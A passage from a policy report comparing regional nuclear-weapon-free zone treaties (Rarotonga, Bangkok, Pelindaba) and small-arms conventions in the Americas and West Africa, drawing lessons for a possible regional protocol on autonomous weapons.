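| China | No territory in the zone | Ratified 1988 | Ratified 1988 |
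| France | Ratified 1996 | Ratified 1996 | Ratified 1996 |
| United Kingdom | Ratified 1997 | Ratified 1997 | Ratified 1997 |
| United States | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified |

The Soviet Union and China signed within months of the treaty's entry into force. They gave up very little, because they tested nuclear weapons elsewhere and had no islands in the region. The Soviet Union attached its own understandings, as it had in Latin America.

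Joining the protocols would have required France to close its test site. France paused testing in 1992, resumed in September 1995, which set off riots in Tahiti, and carried out its last test on 27 January 1996. On 25 March, France, Britain and the United States signed all three protocols in Fiji. The Federation of American Scientists' *South Pacific Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty (Treaty of Rarotonga)* attributes the long American and British delay to French testing, since signing earlier would have meant endorsing a ban that an ally was breaking. The three countries' announcement, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Joint Statement by France, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (1996), refers to the 1995 conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where governments had endorsed nuclear-weapon-free zones.

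The text of the protocols was the same in 1996 as in 1986, but France no longer needed the atolls. The treaty did not end the tests, although it gave Pacific governments a common position from which to oppose them. Its legal effect came afterwards, because France would now have to withdraw formally from Protocol 3, with three months' notice, before testing in the region again.

The United States signed the treaty's protocols thirty years ago but has not ratified them. Forum leaders urged it to ratify in 2014, but the Senate has never approved the protocols, even though the president had told it that ratification would require no changes. The United States is therefore the only nuclear-weapon state that has made no binding promise to the region under the treaty.

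### AUKUS submarines and Chinese missiles

In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence pact under which Australia will buy American nuclear-powered submarines and then build a new class with Britain. The submarines will carry conventional weapons. The University of Queensland's *If AUKUS is all about nuclear submarines, how can it comply with nuclear non-proliferation treaties?* (2023) explains that the Treaty of Rarotonga allows this because it bans nuclear explosive devices, and a reactor is not one. OPANAL's secretary general had accepted the same distinction for British submarines during the Falklands War.

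The three AUKUS governments rely on it too. The 2024 agreement on transferring the technology bans using it in any nuclear explosive device, according to the Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS treaty*. The UK government's *Nuclear Powered Submarine Partnership Agreement* (2025), a treaty with Australia, reaffirms both countries' Rarotonga obligations in its preamble. In March 2026 the partners told the IAEA's governing board that they were in "full compliance" with the treaty and its protocols. The campaign group Salisbury CND reproduces their statement in *Australia submarines* (2026).

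The treaty's dumping ban prevents Australia from disposing of old submarine reactors at sea, though it may store them on land. In the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*, Australia accepts responsibility for the waste from its own submarines. The treaty also requires members to put their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. Powering a warship is not obviously a peaceful use, and the fuel in American and British submarines is enriched to weapons grade. Australia therefore needs a special arrangement with the IAEA to show that it has not diverted any of the fuel.

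Other countries' submarines raise a harder question. American and British submarines are due to begin rotating through a naval base near Perth in 2027. American attack submarines do not now carry nuclear weapons, but the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for them. If a rotating submarine carried one, Australia could call its stay a visit, which it may permit, while a critic could call it stationing, which Australia must prevent. The treaty sets no time limit on visits, so either reading is arguable.

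DAWN (2026), a feminist research network with members across the developing world, argues that the use of Australian bases already violates the treaty's "spirit and intent". The Arms Control Association's *AUKUS as a Nonproliferation Standard?* considers a dual-key arrangement, in which the United States would own nuclear weapons that Australia helped to operate. It concludes that "creative lawyering" could defend even this arrangement as lawful, although it would clearly violate the spirit of the treaty. Both criticisms appeal to the treaty's spirit because its text gives them little support.

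New Zealand had the same difficulty with China in 2026. On 6 July a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a ballistic missile with a dummy warhead about 7,000 kilometres into the Pacific. CSIS's *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (2026) places the landing point inside the Rarotonga zone. China had also landed a missile in the zone in September 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Winston Peters, New Zealand's foreign minister, said the 2026 test went against the treaty's "object and intent" (Liang, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, 2026).

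China is a party to Protocol 3, but that protocol bans only tests of nuclear explosive devices. The treaty's definition of such a device excludes a missile that can be separated from its warhead, and the Asia Media Centre (2026) notes that the missile China tested carried no nuclear device. The omission of missile tests had suited the United States, which routinely tests missiles in the Pacific, and now suited China too.

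In August, Pacific Islands Forum foreign ministers asked for missile tests to be consistent with the Treaty of Rarotonga, according to the regional news agency PINA, although the treaty has no rule on missile tests. In their September communiqué, Forum leaders asked for advance warning of tests. Nauru still broke with the other members over the Chinese test, according to PMN News' *Pacific Forum leaders agree on regional action as Naoero breaks ranks*. A clear rule would have spared the members an argument about whether to single out China.

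### Bangkok's wider zone

Southeast Asian governments asked more of outside powers than South Pacific governments had. The five founding members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) declared a zone of peace, freedom and neutrality in 1971. A nuclear ban was not feasible while American forces used bases in the Philippines and the Soviet navy used one in Vietnam. The last American base in the Philippines closed in 1992. Ten states signed a treaty in Bangkok on 15 December 1995, and it took effect in March 1997.

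The Treaty of Bangkok bans its members from making, acquiring, stationing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons. Like the Treaty of Rarotonga, it lets each member decide on visits by foreign ships and aircraft. The United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok* identifies two elements that go beyond other zones, and the nuclear-weapon states have objected to both.

The Bangkok zone includes its members' exclusive economic zones, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and their continental shelves, the neighbouring seabed. In an economic zone the coastal state controls the fish and the oil, but foreign warships keep nearly the same freedom as on the high seas. The treaty says that it does not affect rights under the law of the sea. This did not reassure the nuclear-weapon states, and ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* lists possible restrictions on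 the passage of nuclear-powered ships among their reasons for staying out.

China's claims in the South China Sea make the problem worse. They cover most of the sea and overlap with the exclusive economic zones of several ASEAN members, so nobody can draw the edge of the nuclear-free zone without taking a position on those claims. China feared that signing the treaty's protocol would weaken them.

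The other element is the security assurance, in which a state that signs the protocol promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against treaty members or anywhere "within the zone". ASEAN's account records the objection that this would rule out firing from the zone at targets outside it. For example, an American submarine in Vietnam's economic zone could not launch a nuclear missile at China, even though no Southeast Asian country was under attack. The Rarotonga assurance protects particular countries and islands, so a submarine in the South Pacific remains free to fire at a target elsewhere. This difference matters greatly to states that rely on hidden submarines to deter an attack.

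### Thirty years without a signature

ASEAN came closest to getting the five nuclear-weapon states to sign the Bangkok Treaty's protocol in 2012. In January Cambodia, then ASEAN's chair, wrote to all five to urge them to sign, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013), an American research institute. ASEAN and China had also agreed on a memorandum on the South China Sea. But France, Russia and Britain submitted reservations or declarations that ASEAN would not accept. Under ASEAN's "package deal" policy, all five were to join together, so it postponed China's signature as well.

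ASEAN changed that policy in July 2023, when its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting a nuclear-weapon state sign alone if it first promised in writing to sign without reservations. In July 2025 ASEAN agreed to let China sign first, according to Wijaya (2026), a student commentary from Universitas Indonesia. Wijaya attributes the change partly to AUKUS, arguing that Indonesia and Malaysia worry about nuclear submarines nearby and that a Chinese signature would put pressure on the other nuclear powers.

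None of this had produced a signature by September 2026, and the Bangkok protocol remains the only one of its kind that no nuclear-weapon state has signed. In their May statement, ASEAN's leaders again invited any nuclear-weapon state that was "ready and willing" to sign without reservations (ASEAN, 2026). The commission of foreign ministers that oversees the treaty met in Manila on 20 July, according to Myanmar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

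### Did the narrower ban win the signatures?

The two treaties seem to show that a region has to choose between a wide ban and one that outside powers will sign. The nuclear-weapon states refused to sign the Bangkok protocol, citing the treaty's coverage of exclusive economic zones and the wording of the security assurance. The American president recommended the Rarotonga protocols to the Senate, arguing that they changed nothing.

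Two cases cannot prove it, however, because the treaties differ in much more than scope. The Strait of Malacca and the South China Sea are among the busiest and most disputed waters in the world, while few navies need to fight in the South Pacific. A treaty with Rarotonga's wording might still have struggled in Southeast Asia.

Rarotonga's narrow scope does not explain why the United States refused to sign its protocols in 1987 but agreed in 1996, since the treaty was equally narrow both times. French nuclear testing explains the delay better. The Senate has not acted on the protocols since then, so a narrow text does not guarantee ratification.

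All five nuclear-weapon states ratified Protocol II of Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco, even though the treaty provides for a zone that extends far into two oceans. A large area of sea is therefore not enough to stop them from ratifying. Their promise in Protocol II protects the treaty's members but does not forbid all use of nuclear weapons within an area. This suggests that the words "within the zone" did more to keep them out of the Bangkok treaty's protocol than the area the zone covers.

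OPANAL's members accepted the interpretive declarations that four of the nuclear powers attached, while ASEAN has held out for signatures without reservations. ASEAN could probably have had several signatures by now if it had accepted similar exceptions, and at least China's if it had not insisted that all five powers sign together. The deadlock is thus partly ASEAN's choice, and a defensible one, since such exceptions weaken the powers' promise.

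Despite these objections, a more modest claim holds. Nuclear-weapon states have accepted regional limits on activities they had already stopped or never planned, but have refused limits on options they still wanted. France agreed not to test in the South Pacific after it had finished testing there, and China agreed to the same limit though it had never tested there. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has agreed to keep its submarines from firing in Southeast Asian waters.

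This is discouraging for a protocol on autonomous weapons, because the major powers are still building up those arsenals and are ready to give up few uses of them. They would be more likely to promise not to use the weapons against a region's members than to keep them out of its seas, where their navies will want to operate uncrewed vessels and aircraft. But a region can bind itself before it has those promises. The treaties of Rarotonga and Bangkok each took effect before any nuclear-weapon state had signed a protocol to it.

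## Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone: the Treaty of Pelindaba

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, despite appeals from several African governments. Fallout reached some of their countries. Ghana froze French assets, and Nigeria broke off diplomatic relations early in 1961. The newly independent states were divided at first. Eight of them drafted a UN resolution against the tests in 1960, but many former French colonies refused to support it and the sponsors never put it to a vote. A similar resolution passed a year later.

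The Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, was founded in 1963. At a summit in Cairo in July 1964, its leaders declared that they were ready to promise, by treaty, not to make or control nuclear weapons. African states signed such a treaty 32 years later, in 1996. The fullest account of the delay is *The Treaty of Pelindaba on the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2002) by Oluyemi Adeniji, the Nigerian diplomat who chaired the drafting.

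### How South Africa blocked a treaty and then made one possible

After France ended its Saharan tests in 1966, African diplomats turned to the global talks that produced the NPT. By the 1970s they saw the main danger inside the continent. South Africa announced in 1970 that it had developed its own process for enriching uranium, and it refused to join the NPT. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite detected preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert, which South Africa abandoned under American, British and French pressure. Two years later an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. A panel of American scientists thought the flash was probably not nuclear, but Adeniji believes it was a South African test.

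Latin America had started its zone without Argentina and Brazil, but Africa could not easily do the same. South Africa was attacking its neighbours, and a treaty without it would have required the countries it threatened to forgo the bomb while South Africa built one. The OAU also refused to negotiate with a government that denied the black majority the vote. Some Africans instead wanted to match South Africa's weapons, and Edem Kodjo, who led the OAU's secretariat until 1983, urged that year's summit to do so.

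F. W. de Klerk became South Africa's president in 1989, began to end apartheid and had the bombs taken apart. The country joined the NPT in July 1991. In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that it had built six nuclear weapons and destroyed them. He attributed the decision to the end of the Cold War and the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. Adeniji suspects another motive: neither de Klerk nor Western governments wanted the African National Congress (ANC), which was about to win power, to inherit the weapons. IAEA inspectors then found the plant's records consistent with the enriched uranium that South Africa had declared.

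UN and OAU experts had been preparing a treaty since 1991 without South African participants. A week after de Klerk's speech, a non-governmental group invited the head of South Africa's atomic energy corporation to a seminar in Harare, where other African specialists questioned him about the bombs. Days later the drafting group admitted South African observers from the government, the ANC and a second liberation movement. The drafters adopted the final text in June 1995 at the corporation's headquarters, Pelindaba, whose name comes from Zulu words meaning "the matter is settled". More than 40 countries signed the treaty in Cairo on 11 April 1996.

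South Africa had destroyed its nuclear bombs before drafting of the treaty began, so the treaty did not disarm the country. As with Argentina and Brazil, it made a decision already taken harder to reverse.

### What is new in the text

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (1996) reproduces the treaty's articles. Like the Treaty of Rarotonga, the African treaty bans nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose and bans stationing them, but it goes further in several ways.

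Article 3 bans members from researching, making or owning nuclear explosive devices "by any means anywhere". The earlier zone treaties did not mention research. The research ban is hard to check because IAEA inspectors track nuclear material and cannot see calculations on a computer. It also depends on the purpose of the work. The United States and the IAEA wanted members to stop producing highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials for a bomb, but the drafters refused because African countries might later want the technology for peaceful uses. A member may therefore have the material and skills to make a bomb as long as it does not work on one. A ban on research into autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty to a greater degree, since much of the software that finds targets also has civilian uses.

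Article 6 requires each member to declare any capacity to make nuclear devices, destroy devices it made before the treaty took effect, and destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. The IAEA and a new African commission would verify this together. Some drafters did not want to rely on the IAEA alone, because it had failed to confirm African warnings about South Africa. In practice, the IAEA did the verification years before the commission existed. Article 6 still matters as a model for regions where one country already has the weapon. Autonomous weapons would raise the same problem wherever a member's army had already bought them.

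Article 11 bars members from attacking nuclear installations in the zone "by conventional or other means". It is the only article in the zone treaties described so far that limits the use of conventional weapons. It arose from Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which alarmed North African governments in particular. But the article binds only the treaty's members, and Israel is not one. The drafters considered a protocol for outside states but dropped it because the countries they had in mind were unlikely to sign.

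The drafters also argued at length about visits by foreign ships and aircraft. They first left out Rarotonga's clause letting each member decide whether to allow them, and the United States expressed regret. They later added it to win over the nuclear-weapon states and some African governments. Ethiopia warned that visits without a time limit could turn into stationing. The final text sets no time limit, but it requires members to use this freedom "without prejudice to the purposes and objectives of the treaty", which gives critics of a very long visit a better argument than Rarotonga does.

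### Thirteen years to enter into force

The treaty needed 28 ratifications to enter into force, a bare majority of the OAU's members. Some diplomats had wanted two-thirds, or 35, but the drafters feared that would take too long. Ratification was still slow. Mauritius ratified eight days after signing, but by December 2001 only 16 countries had ratified, including Algeria, Nigeria and South Africa. In March 2002 the OAU's ministers called for enough ratifications to bring the treaty into force by that July. Burundi provided the 28th on 15 July 2009, according to Harvey, in *African NWFZ Treaty Enters Into Force*.

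The Treaty of Rarotonga needed eight ratifications and the Treaty of Bangkok seven, and each took effect within a year and a half. John Simpson, who wrote the foreword to Adeniji's history, blamed civil wars and other crises for making the Treaty of Pelindaba a lower priority for African governments, while Adeniji blamed slow national procedures. Neither described much opposition to the treaty. The drafters could have reduced the effect of the delay by including a waiver like Latin America's, which allowed willing countries to bind themselves at once. Without one, the treaty was not in force even among the 16 countries that had ratified it by 2001.

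van Wyk and Turianskyi (2021) counted 42 ratifications on the African Union's list of June 2020, and NTI's *African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (ANWFZ) Treaty* gives 43, so progress has almost stopped. Egypt is the most important country still missing. It hosted the signing ceremony and is building a nuclear power station with Russian help, but it has not ratified. During the negotiations some experts argued that Africa could not go ahead while Israel's nuclear position remained unresolved. The group settled the argument by calling for a similar zone in the Middle East, which still does not exist. That probably explains Egypt's position better than any objection to the African text.

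### Libya's signature

Libya signed the treaty in Cairo in 1996. It had belonged to the NPT since 1975, so it had already promised not to seek nuclear weapons. Muammar Qaddafi's government nevertheless bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and later a bomb design, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Libya later told the IAEA that the first centrifuges arrived in 1997. In 2002, Adeniji still called the Libyan programme "modest".

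American and British officials were in secret talks with Libya by 2003. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to the country. In December Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it let foreign inspectors in to remove the equipment. It ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba in 2005.

There is no sign that signing the treaty in 1996 restrained Libya. International law requires signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but nobody enforced this. The African commission did not yet exist, and Western intelligence agencies uncovered the purchases. Libya gave up its program mainly to end sanctions, although some American officials also credited the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The episode reflects worse on the NPT, which was in force and had inspectors, than on an African treaty that was still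 six years from taking effect. No African country is known to have sought a bomb since the treaty took effect in 2009, so it has not faced a comparable test.

### The African Commission on Nuclear Energy

The treaty's parties could set up the commission only once the treaty was in force. The commission is based in Pretoria and has 12 member states, elected for three years, each of which sends one expert. Every party must report to it annually on its nuclear activities.

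The commission also handles complaints. A member that suspects another of a violation must first ask it for an explanation and allow 30 days. If that does not settle the matter, the commission can give the accused state another 45 days and then ask the IAEA to inspect. If the commission finds a violation, the members meet and can take the case to the African Union, which can refer it to the UN Security Council. The commission may set up its own inspections. The procedure is fuller than those of the earlier zones, but it also ends in recommendations rather than penalties.

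Members fund the commission according to an agreed scale, and it may accept outside donations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, finds that the commission's limited budget and technical capacity restrict how well it can monitor the continent. As in Latin America, the IAEA carries out the costly inspections, while the commission has mostly worked on cooperation and advocacy. The United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba* describes plans to train African specialists, share laboratories and sign agreements with other nuclear-weapon-free zones. The commission has also urged African governments to join the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to ICAN, the campaign behind that treaty.

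### The protocols and Diego Garcia

The African treaty won much more support from the nuclear-weapon states than the Treaty of Bangkok, from the same period. Protocol I commits those states not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, and Protocol II bans nuclear tests in the zone. China, France, Britain and the United States signed both protocols on the first day, and Russia signed in November 1996. France ratified them in 1996, China in 1997, Britain in 2001 and Russia in 2011. The African treaty avoids the two features these states objected to in the Treaty of Bangkok, because its zone stops at territorial waters and Protocol I protects particular countries.

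Britain attached much the same exception as it had in Latin America, for aggression backed by a nuclear-armed state, and added one for members that broke their own non-proliferation obligations. It also reserved the right to leave the protocols on three months' notice, although they require twelve.

Protocol III is for outside states that govern territory in the zone, and only France and Spain may join it. France has joined, but Spain, which governs the Canary Islands, has not signed. The protocol is not open to Britain, although Britain controls the most important military site on the treaty's map.

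That site is Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and evicted as many as 2,000 people to make room for an American base, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands* (2026). About 2,500 people, mostly Americans, are stationed there. The United States sent B-2 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, to the island in 2025 during its air campaign in Yemen.

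Mauritius claims the Chagos Islands and insisted that the treaty's map include them. Britain, with American support, wanted them left out, or at least drawn in a box with a note stating that they were not part of the zone. The drafters kept them in and added their own note, which OAU ministers shortened in June 1995 to "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty".

That note let each government keep its own view. When Britain signed the protocols, it declared that it did not accept the islands' inclusion without its consent and that it took on no obligations there. The United States argued that because Britain could join neither the treaty nor Protocol III, neither applied to what British or American forces did on Diego Garcia, and so "no change is required" in American operations.

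The text supports the American reading. Inviting Britain to join Protocol III would have meant treating it as the government responsible for the islands, while Mauritius wanted them on the map as its own territory. Mauritius therefore has a treaty duty to keep nuclear weapons off an island it does not control, and Britain and the United States, which run the base, have accepted no such duty. Russia declared in turn that it did not regard the islands as nuclear-free while the base was there.

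The United States has not ratified the protocols, which went to the Senate in 2011, and there is little evidence that the dispute over Diego Garcia is the reason. The American declaration was meant to remove that obstacle, and the Senate has not approved the Rarotonga protocols either, though they involve no such dispute.

A change of sovereignty would reopen the question. In May 2025 Britain agreed to hand the islands to Mauritius and lease Diego Garcia back for at least 99 years, at a cost of at least £120 million a year. The Trump administration welcomed the deal, but in January 2026 President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, links the reversal to disputes over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations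 against Iran. The British bill to carry out the agreement ran out of time in May. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said the deal could not proceed without American support.

In November, prime ministers Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam agreed to draw up a joint plan by the end of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). The agreement remained unratified. Mauritius maintains that any talks about the base "must have Mauritius at the table", as Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports.

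If the transfer goes ahead, Mauritius, a full member of the treaty, will be sovereign over the island, and the British and American argument from sovereignty will lose its basis. Mauritius could still permit visits by nuclear-armed ships and aircraft, but Article 4 would oblige it to prevent them from being stationed at a base run by foreign forces. It would therefore have to decide how long a bomber can stay before its visit becomes stationing.

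## Regional conventions on small arms in the Americas and West Africa

Regional treaties on small arms may be a better guide than the nuclear-weapon-free zones to what a region can do about autonomous weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and any other government that wanted them would need large plants that inspectors could find. Armed drones are much easier to get. Many countries make them, armed groups build them from commercial parts, and a buyer turned away by one supplier can usually find another. The same has long been true of small arms, the pistols, rifles and machine guns that one person can carry.

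The small arms market in West Africa is hard to control. Most of the weapons come from abroad, and *Arms Transfers to Central, North and West Africa* (Wezeman, 2009) found that a wide variety of countries supply them. Local workshops make more. *The complex dynamics of small arms in West Africa* (Vignard, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2009) reports that at least 400 blacksmiths in southern Ghana make guns, and that each can produce up to 80 a year.

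The comparison between small arms and autonomous weapons has limits. Every army uses rifles, so no treaty bans them, and small arms agreements instead control who may make, sell and import them. A customs officer can also recognize a rifle on sight, but cannot see what a drone's software does.

### The inter-American firearms convention

Mexico, where drug gangs get many of their guns from the United States, pressed for a regional treaty in the 1990s. The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted one in Washington on 13 November 1997. The treaty covers firearms, ammunition, explosives and related materials, and diplomats call it CIFTA, from its Spanish initials.

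CIFTA gives its members three main duties. They must criminalize illicit manufacture and trafficking. Manufacture is illicit if the maker uses trafficked parts, has no government licence or leaves off the required markings. Members must also require every new gun to carry its maker's name, place of manufacture and serial number, and imported guns to carry further markings, so that police can trace a weapon found at a crime scene. They may not release a shipment for export until the importing country and any transit countries have authorized it. This export rule lets a small importing state stop a legal sale from a much larger neighbour, if that neighbour has joined CIFTA.

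According to the OAS, 31 of its 34 member states have ratified CIFTA. The United States, the region's largest gun producer, has signed but not ratified it. President Clinton asked the Senate for its consent on 9 June 1998 (U.S. Senate, 1998), but the Senate has never given it. Opponents argued that the licensing rule, which covers assembly as well as manufacture, could apply to hobbyists who load their own cartridges. Supporters could point to the preamble, under which CIFTA does not oblige members to pass laws on purely domestic gun ownership or trade. The United States has also signed but not ratified the Rarotonga and Pelindaba protocols.

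### How CIFTA shaped the UN Firearms Protocol

CIFTA's parties said in its preamble that they hoped to set a precedent for the rest of the world. Mexico began promoting the convention early, sending the text to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms control treaties in Geneva, ten weeks after the OAS adopted it (*Note verbale dated 98/01/21 from the Permanent Mission of Mexico*, 1998). The Conference, which decides by consensus as the CCW does, took no action on it.

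CIFTA's text had more success in Vienna, where it influenced the drafts of a firearms protocol that governments wanted to attach to a new UN convention against organized crime. The United Nations' *Revised draft Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (1999) still used the phrase "ammunition [, explosives] and other related materials", which is the end of CIFTA's title with one word in square brackets. Japan proposed replacing it throughout with "their parts and components and ammunition", the wording of earlier UN resolutions, and this phrase ended up in the protocol's title. According to a footnote in the United Nations' *Revised draft Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2000), the committee decided at its January 2000 session to remove explosives from the protocol.

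The General Assembly adopted the protocol on 31 May 2001, three and a half years after CIFTA, and it took effect in 2005. The protocol kept much of CIFTA's text. It defines illicit manufacture by the same three tests, requires markings at manufacture and import, and makes exporters wait for the importing country's licence. Both treaties exclude antique guns made before the twentieth century.

The global protocol is narrower, however. CIFTA counts grenades, rockets and missiles as firearms, while the protocol covers only portable weapons with a barrel. The protocol also exempts transfers between states where applying it would interfere with a member's right to act for its national security. Its marking rule allows simple geometric symbols with a code in place of the maker's name, a concession to China, whose factories used such symbols.

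CIFTA is an example of a regional rule becoming a global one, though it was not the only cause. UN bodies had already called for a firearms treaty in 1998, and the protocol could be added to the negotiations on the crime convention. CIFTA supplied a working text. It dealt with smugglers and unlicensed makers, so it did not require any government to give up weapons. A regional ban on autonomous weapons would require armies to give something up, and would probably be harder to bring to a global forum.

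The global protocol has more than 120 parties. China ratified it in 2023, 22 years after its adoption, but the other two major powers, the United States and Russia, have not signed it.

### West Africa's moratorium, 1998 to 2006

West African governments went further than those in the Americas by restricting their own purchases. The idea came from Mali, where the government had been fighting Tuareg and Arab rebels in the north. After a successful peace process, President Alpha Konaré proposed a regional freeze on importing, exporting and making light weapons. The leaders of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, declared a three-year moratorium in Abuja on 31 October 1998, the first of its kind in the world. They renewed it in 2001.

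The moratorium was a political promise. The Arms Control Association's *African States Extend Light Weapons Moratorium* notes that it was not legally binding and had no means of monitoring compliance. A code of conduct adopted in December 1999 filled some of the gaps by directing each country to set up a national commission on small arms and by creating a procedure for exemptions. A member that wanted to import weapons applied to the ECOWAS secretariat, which told the other members. If none objected within 30 days, the purchase could go ahead.

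An official review in 2002 and 2003 recommended a stronger system, and in January 2003 the region's leaders asked the secretariat to study a binding convention. Oxfam's *From Moratorium to a Convention on Small Arms* describes how campaign groups, without waiting for the result, held workshops across the region and wrote their own draft, which became the basis of the official text. The leaders signed the convention on 14 June 2006. It needed nine ratifications, and Benin supplied the ninth on 29 September 2009, almost eleven years after the moratorium began.

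### The transfer ban and how a member gets an exemption

Article 3 of the ECOWAS convention requires members, as a starting point, to ban all transfers of small arms and light weapons into, out of or through their territory. Light weapons are those that a small team operates, such as mortars and anti-tank missile launchers. The ban also covers ammunition and parts. Members must ban without exception any transfer to armed groups, mercenaries or private security companies that the importing government has not authorized.

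A government can ask for an exemption to meet its legitimate defence and security needs or to take part in a peace operation. The procedure has four steps:

1. The government sends a request to the ECOWAS Commission, which has replaced the old secretariat. It must give the type, quantity and serial numbers of the weapons, the supplier and any brokers, the route, the storage arrangements, the final user and the purpose.
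2. The Commission tests the request against the grounds for refusal in Article 6 and sends a confidential opinion to the member states.
3. The member states decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the request goes to the Mediation and Security Council, a smaller body of member states, for a final decision.
4. If the answer is yes, the Commission issues a certificate, which has to accompany the application for an import or export licence.

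Article 6 bars transfers that would break a UN embargo and transfers of arms meant for violating humanitarian law, oppressing people or prolonging a conflict. It also bars transfers that involve corruption or would divert too much money from development, and transfers of weapons that lack the required markings or are likely to reach unauthorized users.

Consensus favours restraint in ECOWAS because the ban is already in place, and a deadlock leaves the buyer without weapons until the council decides. In the CCW, by contrast, one objection can prevent a rule.

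The convention also has stronger penalties than the nuclear zones. A member can complain to the Commission, and the Mediation and Security Council can order an inquiry, impose sanctions or send the case to the ECOWAS Court of Justice. Individuals can also go to the court. A state that the court finds in violation faces the sanctions in ECOWAS's founding treaty, including loss of voting rights. As far as is publicly known, ECOWAS has never imposed these sanctions over small arms.

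### What the evaluations found

The best figures on exemptions come from the moratorium years. *Small Arms Control in West Africa* (Ebo and Mazal, 2003) counts 47 exemptions in 2001 and 2002. Côte d'Ivoire received 19 of them, all in 2002, the year its civil war broke out. Nigeria and Sierra Leone received seven each, and five other countries shared the remaining 14.

Ebo and Mazal take the applications as proof of some compliance, since a government that meant to ignore the rule would not have applied. That is fair, but seven of the 15 members received no exemption and so are missing from the records. They include Burkina Faso, Liberia and Togo, the three countries that UN reports of the period linked to smuggling and that most needed watching. The UN had found that Burkina Faso and Liberia helped to supply rebels in Sierra Leone, and that Burkina Faso and Togo had issued false end-user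 certificates, which name a weapon's final recipient, for rebels in Angola.

Guinea did the same in mid-2003, when its government imported mortar rounds and other ammunition from Iran and passed them to rebels attacking the Liberian capital. The cargo papers described the shipment as "detergent" and "technical equipment". Francis Langumba Keili, a Sierra Leonean security official who describes the case in the journal issue edited by Vignard and colleagues, concluded that governments "routinely flouted" both the moratorium and the convention. The convention was not yet in force when Keili wrote, so his conclusion applies mostly to the voluntary moratorium.

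The national commissions had an equally uneven start. By 2002 every country except Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia reported having one, but Ebo and Mazal found that some existed in name only. Ghana had announced its commission in 1998 but had still not inaugurated it. The UN programme that supported the moratorium gave each commission 25,000 dollars in start-up money.

The national small arms commissions have grown since then. Chounet-Cambas, Henry and Joly (2025), in *National Action Plans as Tools for Effective Small Arms Control*, reviewed 15 national plans and interviewed 25 officials and practitioners for the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva. They credit the commissions with real improvements in managing government stockpiles. Benin reported marking all its security forces' weapons and destroying 18,000 weapons and 250 tonnes of old ammunition, and Senegal reported marking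 20,000 guns. Progress was much weaker on border control, civilian ownership and homemade guns. Benin issued no civilian gun licences between 2010 and 2023, partly because the government had not put its revised law into effect. Most commissions still depend on foreign donors.

These gains are in the areas that governments control directly. Progress is harder elsewhere. In Ghana, for example, homemade guns account for around 80 per cent of the weapons that police and security forces seize. Regional seizure totals would help show whether the convention has reduced smuggling, but Chounet-Cambas and colleagues found reporting too inconsistent to assess results across the region. They also caution that the data are not sufficient to link any of these measures to fewer violent deaths.

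Banini (2023), a political scientist, found that compliance varied between countries and examined whether governments' legitimacy at home explained the difference. *Securitizing small arms and light weapons in support of regional security*, the study behind that article, starts from the premise that little is known about whether the moratorium or the convention reduced the flow of arms. Estimates of the number of weapons do not answer that question. Ebo and Mazal cite 7 million small arms in West Africa in 2003, while Banini cites 8 million in the hands of non-state groups alone, and both figures are rough.

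Secrecy is part of the problem. Article 5 requires ECOWAS to publish an annual report of every exemption and refusal, but totals for recent years are hard to find. In 2009 Wezeman saw no indication that governments' reports on their imports would become public, and warned that nobody could judge how well the system worked without those reports. The procedure is still in use. In August 2026 officials in Accra practised filling in simulated applications, according to ECOWAS (2026). A month earlier, at a similar course in The Gambia, the ECOWAS representative called the procedure "a confidence-building mechanism among ECOWAS Member States". Building confidence may be its most reliable benefit, since governments have less reason to fear a neighbour's purchases when they are reported.

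### Did outside suppliers respect the ban?

Unlike the nuclear zones, the convention has no protocol for outside states to sign. Article 12 only directs the Commission and the members to talk to arms manufacturers and suppliers and win their support. West African leaders had some reason to expect that support. In their 1998 declaration, circulated by the United Nations (1998), they welcomed the "highly positive attitude" of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls on arms sales. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Iran.

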